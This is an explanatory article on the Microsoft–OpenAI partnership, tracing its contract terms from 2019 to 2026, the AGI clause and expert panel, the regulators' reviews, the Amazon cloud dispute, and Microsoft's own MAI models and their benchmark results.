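# The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership and Microsoft's own frontier models

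## How the partnership began and what the 2019 and 2023 terms gave each side

Microsoft has been a partner of OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that makes ChatGPT, since July 2019. It has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and built those models into Bing, Windows and its office software. Since 2024 Microsoft has also run its own laboratory under Mustafa Suleyman, whose models have replaced OpenAI's for some tasks in Microsoft's products. Whether Microsoft is becoming OpenAI's rival, remaining its partner or both depends heavily on the two companies' agreements, which they have revised several times.

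When the partnership began, each side had something the other lacked. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, whose investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The subsidiary needed capital because it planned to train ever more powerful models, which required expensive computing. It intended to license some of its technology to cover the cost, because building a product, which OpenAI (2019) acknowledged was the obvious way, "would mean changing our focus". Microsoft had the computers and the customers. It also trained its own models, including a family called Turing, but OpenAI came to be widely regarded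 as the leading developer, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

The contracts depend on a few common software industry terms. Cloud computing means renting computers in another company's data centers instead of buying them, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud business. AI developers need a specialised cloud with large numbers of AI chips, fast networks between them, and a great deal of power and cooling. An application programming interface (API) lets a developer's software send text to a model on the owner's servers and get an answer back, for a fee that usually depends on the amount of text. The developer never gets a copy of the model. A licence can go further and grant rights to the technology itself, which the licensee can then build into its own products. Vertical integration means that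 one company owns several stages of production, in this case data centers, models and the products that use them. In 2019 Microsoft owned the data centers and the products, and it turned to OpenAI for the models.

### The first deals, 2019 and 2020

On July 22, 2019, the companies announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Their joint press release listed three terms (Microsoft, 2019): the two would build Azure supercomputing technology together, OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new technology. OpenAI also named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, but the word "preferred" seemed to leave OpenAI some freedom to sell its technology through others.

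The private contract was stricter than that. The CMA found that the 2019 agreements made Microsoft solely responsible for commercializing new technology from the partnership, and that OpenAI gained permission to do so only in 2021. It is unclear how this fits with OpenAI's first commercial product, the API it opened to developers in June 2020, because the CMA redacted part of the passage. The contract also entitled Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but Microsoft never did, and the 2023 agreements removed the right.

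Moving to a single cloud supplier took OpenAI time and made it harder to leave. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found, from a staff review of OpenAI's public code, that the company was still migrating to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after the deal. By then Microsoft had built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI's use, which Microsoft ranked among the five largest publicly disclosed in the world. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at a trial that the company also gave OpenAI discounts on computing in the early years and expected promotional benefits in return (Quartz, 2026).

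In September 2020 the partners extended their exclusive arrangement from computing to a model. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusive" and assured developers that their access through the API would not change. Both descriptions were accurate. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", which let it build the technology directly into its products. Other firms could still pay to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which ran on Azure.

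### Ten billion dollars and a fear of becoming IBM

Microsoft invested a further $2 billion in 2021, according to Quartz's account of the 2026 trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. By April 2022 Nadella was preparing a much larger investment and was worried about it. "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft," he wrote in an internal email, according to People Matters. IBM had been the senior partner when the two companies worked together on the personal computer, but Microsoft came out the stronger. The email became public in May 2026, when a lawyer for Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, presented it to the jury.

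On the stand, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft had to divert computing from its own AI teams to supply OpenAI, and was "taking a massive dependency" on another company for much of its core technology. A defendant's testimony four years after the event should be treated with some caution, but the email predates the deal and is consistent with it. Nadella's fear did not rule out a profit motive. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* mentioned the fear alongside a projected return of $92 billion. OpenAI had capped Microsoft's profit at that amount, according to reports cited by the FTC's staff.

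In January 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI without giving an amount. The press reported a figure of $10 billion, which the CMA later confirmed. Other terms are known only from press reports. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would take nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered its investment. Two people familiar with the deal told the magazine that much of the deal's value would come as Azure computing.

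Under the announced terms, Azure would be the only cloud for all of OpenAI's work, across research, products and the API. The CMA described further terms in the contract, which was to run until 2030. OpenAI had to buy dedicated supercomputers from Microsoft and host every model and service on Azure. Nobody but Microsoft could hold a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI kept identical rights for itself. Each company could sell the technology independently, subject to restrictions that the CMA redacted, and each paid the other a share of certain revenue. Neither company's announcement gave the percentages.

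OpenAI continued to decide which models to develop and what research to pursue. OpenAI (2023) stressed that the nonprofit still governed the company. Microsoft had few voting rights beyond the usual protections for a financial investor, and it had no seat on any of OpenAI's boards. Its investment, $13 billion in all, bought a supply contract, a licence and a claim on profits.

### The AGI clause and the bar on Microsoft

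The most important exclusion from Microsoft's licence was AGI. OpenAI offered to license only "pre-AGI technologies" in the first announcement, and the later contracts also excluded AGI. OpenAI stated on its website, as quoted by Fanatical Futurist (2023), that the commercial terms with Microsoft "only apply to pre-AGI technology" and that the nonprofit's board, then six people, would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

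The clause followed from the nonprofit's mission. Investors could profit from technology developed before AGI, but the nonprofit would keep AGI itself. The clause also gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, because OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, could cut off Microsoft's access to the most valuable models by determining that they were AGI. The standard of "most economically valuable work" is loose enough that the two companies could disagree in good faith for years about whether a model met it.

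In late December 2024, Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* relayed a claim that the companies had agreed to measure AGI by profits. Neither company had announced such a term. If the report is right, the board had much less discretion than OpenAI's website suggested, and the threat to Microsoft was remote, because OpenAI's 2024 revenue was only about $3.5 billion, by the CMA's figure, and any large profit was far off. A profit test would certainly have weakened the clause as a bargaining tool, but Thurrott's conclusion that OpenAI was "more stuck with Microsoft than the reverse" goes too far, given how much of Microsoft's product line ran on OpenAI's models.

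Until the companies changed their agreement in October 2025, it also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own before 2030, The Decoder reported. The announcements of 2019, 2020 and 2023 did not mention this restriction. Microsoft still developed smaller models such as Phi, and in March 2024 it acquired certain assets of the AI start-up Inflection. But the restriction ruled out the most direct way to end the dependence that Nadella had described.

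### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, by far OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision less than an hour before the public announcement. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab. On November 20, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. The next morning, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, confirmed that the company would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. That evening, OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

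Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, but it had no vote on Altman's removal and no warning of it. Its offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff was still credible, because it already held the licence and the computers they would need to continue much the same work at Microsoft. Nadella said in an interview that week that "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow", Microsoft had the rights, the people, the computing and the data to continue. He had good reason to sound confident at the time, but his email of the year before and how hard Microsoft worked to get Altman reinstated suggest that he would much rather not have had to continue without OpenAI.

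The CMA, which read internal documents from both companies, judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the outcome. The dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft, and OpenAI's own executives and staff applied much of the pressure to reverse it, although Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Microsoft had a say, through Altman, in who joined the new board, but the CMA did not find this influence decisive. At the trial, Nadella acknowledged that he had rejected one possible OpenAI director, the former Google executive Diane Greene, because Microsoft competed with Google. Microsoft obtained a non-voting observer's seat on the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.

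### What the regulators found

The crisis prompted the CMA's inquiry. British merger law distinguishes "material influence" over a company's policy from "de facto control", the ability to determine that policy. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019, and the time limit for reviewing how it acquired that influence had long passed. The CMA therefore had jurisdiction only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

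In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI but had "a high degree of material influence" over it. The strongest evidence of that influence was that Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's computing supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with firms that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI also consulted Microsoft about collaborating with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. As evidence against control, the CMA cited OpenAI's success in finding new investors, its deal with Apple (to which Microsoft seems in the end not to have objected) and its independent choice of what to build.

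OpenAI changed its evidence during the CMA's inquiry. It first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but by September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs" and giving examples of how Microsoft had used it. OpenAI was also reworking its computing arrangements with Microsoft around then, so it may have had a motive for the second account as well as the first. The CMA's narrow decision relied partly on changes the companies had made two months earlier, and it did not clear either company of harming competition.

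The FTC's staff report, published in January 2025, also covered Amazon's and Google's investments in the AI developer Anthropic. It used the term "circular spending" for investing in a developer that must spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud. This limits the investor's risk, because if the developer fails, the cloud company can use the machines itself or rent them to others. BNN Bloomberg (2025) applied the term directly to Microsoft, noting that much of its support for OpenAI came as Azure credits. Some of the money did come back to Microsoft. In recorded testimony that the jury heard in 2026, a Microsoft executive put the company's total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion.

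The staff were more concerned about what the cloud companies could learn. Internal documents showed that at least one company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Elsewhere, executives agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" by building models alongside those of a partner they had already funded. The staff withheld names, so none of these remarks can be attributed to Microsoft, but they show that cloud companies in its position had considered both relying on a partner's models and learning from them how to compete.

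### January 2025: a right of first refusal

By 2024 OpenAI was looking beyond Azure for more computing power. Microsoft had already allowed it to sign a cloud deal with Oracle worth roughly $10 billion, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Changes to OpenAI's Azure Exclusivity on New Cloud Capacity*.

On January 21, 2025, the companies made such exceptions standard. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer it the business first but could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also let OpenAI build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. That cleared the way for Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that proposed to spend an initial $100 billion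 on data centers for OpenAI.

Microsoft received a large new Azure commitment from OpenAI and kept most of the existing terms. Its access to OpenAI's intellectual property, the revenue sharing in both directions, and its exclusivity over the API would all continue until 2030. OpenAI could now train a model in an Oracle data center, but it still had to serve that model to API customers from Azure.

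## What the agreements of October 2025 and April 2026 changed

OpenAI spent most of 2025 trying to turn its capped-profit subsidiary into a more conventional company, and it needed Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft was the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors, and the restructuring took nearly a year to negotiate, according to *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* (Ford and Ghaffary, Bloomberg, 2025). The companies announced a new agreement on October 28, 2025, and amended it on April 27, 2026. Each time they published a short list of terms instead of the contract, so some important figures come only from unnamed sources in the press. The table marks those figures "reportedly".

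| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 28, 2025 | From April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud exclusivity | API only on Azure; right of first refusal on new computing capacity | API only on Azure until AGI; no right of first refusal | None; OpenAI's products ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's IP licence | Exclusive, through 2030, excluding AGI | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032, even after AGI; research methods until AGI or through 2030 | Non-exclusive; models and products through 2032; no published term on research methods |
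| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Through 2030, reportedly 20% of revenue | Same reported rate until a panel verifies AGI | Same rate through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of certain revenue through 2030 | No announced change | None |
| AGI clause | OpenAI's board decides | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | OpenAI's payments no longer depend on AGI; no published term on the panel |
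| OpenAI's freedom to work with others | Other clouds for capacity that Microsoft does not supply | Any supplier of computing; joint products with other firms, with API products only on Azure | Every product on any cloud |
| Microsoft's freedom to work with others | Reportedly no pursuit of AGI on its own before 2030 | AGI alone or with others, with compute thresholds if it uses OpenAI's IP | No announced change |

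### October 2025: a shareholding and a longer licence

In the restructuring, OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received 26% of the equity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and decided not to oppose it.

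Microsoft ended up with a stake of roughly 27%, valued at approximately $135 billion in the joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025). The percentage is "as-converted" and "diluted", meaning that it counts securities that could turn into shares as if they already had. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5%. The $135 billion was a paper value based on investors' $500 billion valuation of OpenAI at the time, but it was about ten times what Microsoft had invested and well above OpenAI's reported $92 billion cap on Microsoft's profit. In return, Fortune reported, the agreement lifted a restriction dating from 2019 on OpenAI's ability to raise capital.

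Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 instead of 2030 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies did not explain. Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, called this the most important part of the deal. The only new exclusion was OpenAI's consumer hardware.

Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research was shorter, lasting through 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The companies defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and gave models intended only for research or internal use as an example. They excluded model architecture, weights (the numbers that training produces), the code for running and fine-tuning a model, and data center technology, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. Lockwood, who summarised the terms on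 his website, found the distinction unclear, and it is hard to apply. Broadly, Microsoft could keep running and adapting OpenAI's finished models through 2032, but it would lose access earlier to the methods for making new ones. It might also lose access to any strong model that OpenAI kept for its own staff, because that model would count as research.

On computing, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. The companies gave no timetable for the purchases. The exchange was sensible for both sides: OpenAI could choose its suppliers freely, and Microsoft got a very large order without having to build everything OpenAI wanted. (By the quarter ending September 2026, OpenAI was bringing Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11% of its total, as Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from its quarterly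 filing.)

Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API, except for US national security customers. OpenAI could now release some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without using Azure.

### The AGI panel and the compute thresholds

The October agreement kept OpenAI's right to declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. The AGI clause lost most of its value as a threat because OpenAI could no longer trigger it alone, and Microsoft would keep access to the models and products through 2032 even after a verified declaration.

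A lot of money would still have depended on the panel's decision. Verification would have ended the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusivity and its access to research methods, so OpenAI would have had good reason to want it and Microsoft to oppose it. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, how many there would be or how long they would have to decide. Nor did they publish the test. In a joint statement on Microsoft's blog in February 2026, they referred to a "contractual definition of AGI" without quoting it. That definition may or may not match the one on OpenAI's website, or the profit measure the press reported in 2024.

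The most important change for Microsoft's own laboratory was that Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* described the earlier ban as applying to AGI built with OpenAI's research.

The one remaining condition was that if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the resulting models would be "subject to compute thresholds". These thresholds are presumably a ceiling on the amount of computing used to train a model. The companies described them only as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models, and published neither a number nor a consequence for exceeding it.

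Microsoft could therefore start from OpenAI's technology, which would save time but limit the model's size, or train a frontier model without that technology, for which the published terms set no limit. In October 2025 the limit was too high to matter immediately. It would matter more as training runs grew, so a company planning several generations ahead had a reason to keep OpenAI's IP out of its models from the beginning.

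### The dispute over Amazon

The October agreement allowed OpenAI to develop products jointly with other companies. Any that were APIs had to run on Azure, while the rest could run on any cloud. A deal with Amazon four months later showed that it was hard to distinguish API products from other products.

On February 27, 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, became the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents. Microsoft and OpenAI issued their joint statement the same day. Microsoft was "excited to see" what OpenAI and Amazon would build, and both companies said the terms of their own partnership had not changed. Frontier would continue to run on Azure, and so would any "stateless"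 API call to an OpenAI model that resulted from the work with Amazon.

The word "stateless" had not appeared in the October announcement. A stateless API keeps nothing between requests, so a developer's software has to send the model everything it needs each time. A stateful service stores earlier steps, files and results, which is useful for an agent that works on a task for hours. OpenAI and Amazon were planning a stateful service, the "Stateful Runtime Environment", which was at the center of the dispute, according to TechSpot. If Microsoft's exclusivity covered only stateless calls, Amazon could arguably host the new service. But an agent still has to call a model at every step, and Microsoft could argue that those calls belonged on Azure.

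By March 18 the disagreement was public. Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Reuters (Tanna, 2026, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*). Microsoft's executives reportedly thought OpenAI's approach was technically unworkable and would break the spirit of the agreement, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper. The threat was probably meant to reach OpenAI and Amazon, since the companies were still trying to settle the matter before Frontier's launch on AWS. The concession that OpenAI might be complying with the letter of the contract also suggests that Microsoft's case was weaker than the quotation implies.

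Microsoft never sued. The April amendment allowed OpenAI to sell all its products on any cloud, so it no longer mattered whether Frontier on AWS counted as an API. Neither company described the amendment as a settlement, but it came less than six weeks after the report. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want the change. In a memo that leaked the week before the amendment, quoted by Windows Central, OpenAI described customer demand since the Amazon deal as "frankly staggering".

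### April 2026: the end of exclusivity

Under the April 2026 amendment, as published by OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products are to ship first on Azure.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return no longer pays OpenAI part of the proceeds when it resells OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but now have a total cap. The percentage is 20%, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026).

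The companies did not publish the cap. In May, The Information reported that it was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Palyekar noted that Reuters could not verify the figure. If it is right and the rate is 20%, OpenAI will finish paying once it earns $190 billion in revenue that counts towards the cap. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gave an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. That implies uncapped payments of $135 billion and revenue of about $675 billion, a very optimistic forecast. With that much revenue, the payments would stop well before 2030. If revenue grows more slowly, OpenAI might never reach the cap, in which case the cap would cost Microsoft nothing.

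Microsoft therefore gave up a possible windfall for greater certainty. Under the October terms it could have collected 20% of OpenAI's revenue, however large, but a panel could have ended the payments at any time by verifying AGI. Since April it can count on the payments, up to the cap, whatever OpenAI builds. It may also receive a share of OpenAI's sales through Amazon. The companies confirmed in February that the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds, and nothing in the April terms excludes them.

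Analysts at Directions on Microsoft, a research firm that follows the company, disagreed about what the deal showed (Foley 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Wes Miller saw it as an acknowledgement that neither company was clearly ahead any more, and thought the change might ease regulators' concerns about lock-in. David Berry thought Microsoft had the better position, because it could offer customers the best models from several developers, while OpenAI would have to be the best to attract cloud providers. Berry's argument is persuasive for Azure, where customers can already choose between models, but less so for OpenAI, which had just gained access to the customers of Microsoft's largest cloud rivals.

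### If OpenAI declares AGI in 2027

If OpenAI's board declared in 2027 that a new model was AGI, the consequences for Microsoft would depend on which set of terms was in force.

Under the terms before October 2025, a decision by OpenAI's board that a new model was AGI would have been final. Microsoft would have kept the models it already had, but TechRepublic reported that it risked losing access to later ones. Azure's exclusivity and the revenue share, like the other pre-AGI terms, would presumably not have covered the new model either, so OpenAI could have sold it through Amazon and kept the proceeds. Payments on older models would probably have continued until 2030, although neither company published that detail. Microsoft could not have responded by building AGI itself, because the terms prohibited it.

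Under the October 2025 terms, the declaration of AGI goes to the expert panel. If the panel rejects it, the licence, exclusivity and payments continue. If the panel verifies it, Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products, including the new model, for about five more years, but loses its exclusivity, its right to research methods and its 20% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI might still owe something for earlier years, since the companies had agreed to spread the payments over a longer period. The compute thresholds applied only "prior to AGI being declared", so Microsoft would apparently be free to train models of any size with whatever OpenAI technology it still had.

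Under the April 2026 terms, a decision by the board or the panel that a model is AGI changes very little. Microsoft's licence is already non-exclusive and still runs through 2032. OpenAI can already sell on any cloud, and it keeps paying Microsoft through 2030 unless it reaches the cap first. Microsoft pays nothing in either case. The one possible exception is Microsoft's access to research methods, which depends on whether the October term is still in force.

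### What the published terms leave open

The April announcement does not cover research IP, the panel, the compute thresholds or the $250 billion Azure commitment. An amendment normally leaves in place the terms it does not address, and the companies' wording fits that reading because they renewed the licence for "models and products", which the October agreement had kept separate from research. The research right and the thresholds have therefore probably survived, in which case the panel still has a purpose. Foley's conclusion that the AGI condition was gone is correct for the payments, but the published text does not settle it for research.

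"First on Azure" is also vague. The companies did not specify whether a product must reach Azure a day or a year before AWS, or whether the rule covers every new feature. BTW Media listed how the arrangement works in practice among the questions to watch. The oddly worded exception lets OpenAI launch elsewhere if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the necessary capabilities, which literally requires both conditions. Foley took it to mean either, which makes more commercial sense. Under that reading, Microsoft could release OpenAI from the rule by declining to support a product.

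Neither company appears to have announced a further amendment by early December 2026. The July article *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) presented the partnership as newly revised, but it listed the April terms.

Microsoft's current stake is harder to establish, though its quarterly filing still put it at approximately 27% on March 31, 2026. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June, recorded $6.5 billion of net gains from its OpenAI investments, mainly a "dilution gain" from the restructuring. Such a gain arises when new investors reduce a shareholder's percentage of a company but the company is worth more.

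Microsoft's 27% stake may have shrunk since March, because OpenAI has raised more money. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a July 31 *Financial Times* report that Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment and held roughly 5%. In November OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A 27% stake would be worth nearly $340 billion at that valuation, but this is better treated as an upper estimate.

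OpenAI may have to answer some of these questions if it goes public. In June 2026 it confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the public in the United States, but it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A company must make its S-1 public before it lists, and the document normally describes its most important contracts, although the company can redact some figures.

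## The laboratory Microsoft built and where it uses its models

In March 2024, while its contract with OpenAI still barred it from pursuing AGI on its own, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that trained its own language models and ran a chatbot called Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and then Inflection, became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI (MAI). Karén Simonyan, another Inflection co-founder, became its chief scientist. The division also took over Bing, the Edge browser and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, so it was both a product group and a laboratory from the start.

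Microsoft hired Inflection's researchers and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. The licence cost about $650 million, according to press reports, and Inflection continued under new management with few of its original staff. The result was much like an acquisition, because the buyer of a young AI company mostly wants its researchers and the right to use what they have made. Inflection's investors reportedly got their money back from the licence fee rather than by selling their shares. Hiring people and licensing technology do not normally require the advance notice to US regulators that a takeover of that size does.

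Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection as a merger, even though no shares had changed hands. It decided in September 2024 that a team and its know-how, together with the licence, could amount to a business under British law. It cleared the deal after a first-stage review because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The decision still established that the CMA could review similar hirings.

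### From MAI-1 to a superintelligence team

Within two months of the hiring, The Information reported that Microsoft was training a large model called MAI-1, with roughly 500 billion parameters, compared with more than 1 trillion for GPT-4. Two employees told The Information that MAI-1 was not an Inflection model, although it might build on Inflection's training data and other technology.

More than a year passed before MAI released a general language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* reports that MAI trained it on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI had used more than 100,000 for its Grok model. Suleyman told Semafor that the model was "punching way above its weight" because his team had chosen its data carefully and avoided using computing power on text that taught the model little. The chip counts don't measure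 the model's quality, and Microsoft's products continued to rely on OpenAI.

The October 2025 agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI, and Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on November 6. He told Fortune (2025) that the old contract had also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, which was "a big limitation" for a company of its size. He called the team's goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. The first applications he had in mind were an AI companion, healthcare and clean energy. This goal differs from a race to build the most autonomous system possible, but it is a statement of intent, with little detail about how Microsoft would build humanist superintelligence or keep it under control.

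In March 2026 Microsoft separated the laboratory from the products. Jacob Andreou took charge of a combined Copilot division for consumers and businesses and reported to Nadella. Suleyman stayed at MAI to concentrate on building models, which now had to compete for use in products he didn't run.

### The models of June 2026

MAI's early successes were in speech and images. In April, Suleyman (2026), in *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*, introduced a transcription model that covered 25 languages and worked 2.5 times as fast as Azure's existing fast service. (Foundry is Microsoft's marketplace for AI models.) Seven more models followed at Microsoft's Build conference in June, though the technology site The Stack pointed out that five were updates to existing Microsoft models. The most important new model was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, which works through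 intermediate steps before it answers.

MAI-Thinking-1 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion at a time. It is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts and a small component that sends each piece of text to just a few of them. The total number of parameters largely determines how much the model can store, while the number in use largely determines what it costs to run. The model can take in 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, enough for a 600-page document, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*.

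It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, as jianyuh (2026) noted from the technical report. Microsoft described the SWE-Bench Pro result as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It tested its own model but took its rivals' scores from other sources instead of running their models under the same conditions. Small differences in the tools and time a model gets can change scores on coding tests, so a narrow lead or deficit is weak evidence of which model is better.

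Microsoft also compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* reports that human raters on Surge, a company that supplies people to judge AI outputs, preferred Microsoft's model overall in a blind comparison. This is better evidence about everyday use than a mathematics score, though Microsoft commissioned the test. Nobody outside the company had published an evaluation of the model when the newsletter article *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* appeared in mid-2026.

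The other new language model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, was a small one for programming, with 5 billion active parameters. Microsoft built it into its coding assistant GitHub Copilot and its code editor VS Code. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* described it as comparable to Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, but cheaper. In June, Microsoft was competing with its rivals' mid-range and low-end models, and it did not claim to have the best model overall.

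### Clean lineage

Microsoft stressed that it had trained MAI-Thinking-1 from the ground up "on clean data, without distillation from third-party models". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It is a relatively cheap way to improve a model, and some of Microsoft's earlier models had drawn on models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*.

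Keeping to that rule takes some effort because the web is now full of text written by chatbots. A developer that collects this text trains indirectly on OpenAI's outputs, even if it doesn't mean to. Microsoft AI (2026) stated in its technical report that it used no model-written text in pretraining, tried to remove any from the pages it collected, and avoided open-source training datasets. It also excluded the model-sharing site Hugging Face and its mirrors entirely, according to a summary by finisky in *MAI-Thinking-1*. The pretraining data came to 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human writing and code.

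The "clean" data can still include text that Microsoft had no permission to use. The programmer Simon Willison found that most of the web text came from Microsoft's own crawl of about 1.2 trillion public pages, which filtering reduced to 794 billion. He thinks the model has "the same licensing problems" as the other major ones (Willison, 2026). *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, by zrss, explains that Microsoft distilled from its own earlier models in the later stages of training. This is consistent with Microsoft's claim, which rules out distillation only from other companies' models.

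Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models when it took the slower route of building its own. One likely reason is that the contract's compute thresholds apply only to models that use OpenAI's technology, so the two companies have less to argue about if no OpenAI output goes into a model. The licence also ends in 2032, and Microsoft will presumably want to keep selling and improving its models after that.

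Microsoft also has commercial reasons. It offers a service called Frontier Tuning, in which customers adapt an MAI model to their own work and control the result, and it plans to license the weights of its next large model to selected partners. Both would be riskier if OpenAI could claim rights to the model. A laboratory that learns by copying a stronger model also depends on someone else to build that model. "We actually have to be truly self-sufficient in AI," Suleyman said in an interview at Build, reported in eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*.

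### MAI-Base-2 and the comparison with OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Microsoft announced that it had finished pretraining a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. The run took 38 days in August and September on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, or about 14.6 million chip-hours. By Microsoft's measurements, MAI-Base-2 needed 4.2 to 12.3 times fewer calculations than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a leading open-weight model from China, to reach comparable results on several evaluations (Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*). It was also 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficient as MAI-Base-1, the model underlying MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft achieved part of the gain by raising the share of the chips' capacity used by the model's expert layers from 24% to 35%.

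These are large improvements, but the DeepSeek model may be fairly easy to beat on efficiency. Five weeks earlier, the start-up Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the same model with about 50 times fewer calculations. The two companies used different tests, so their ratios cannot be compared directly.

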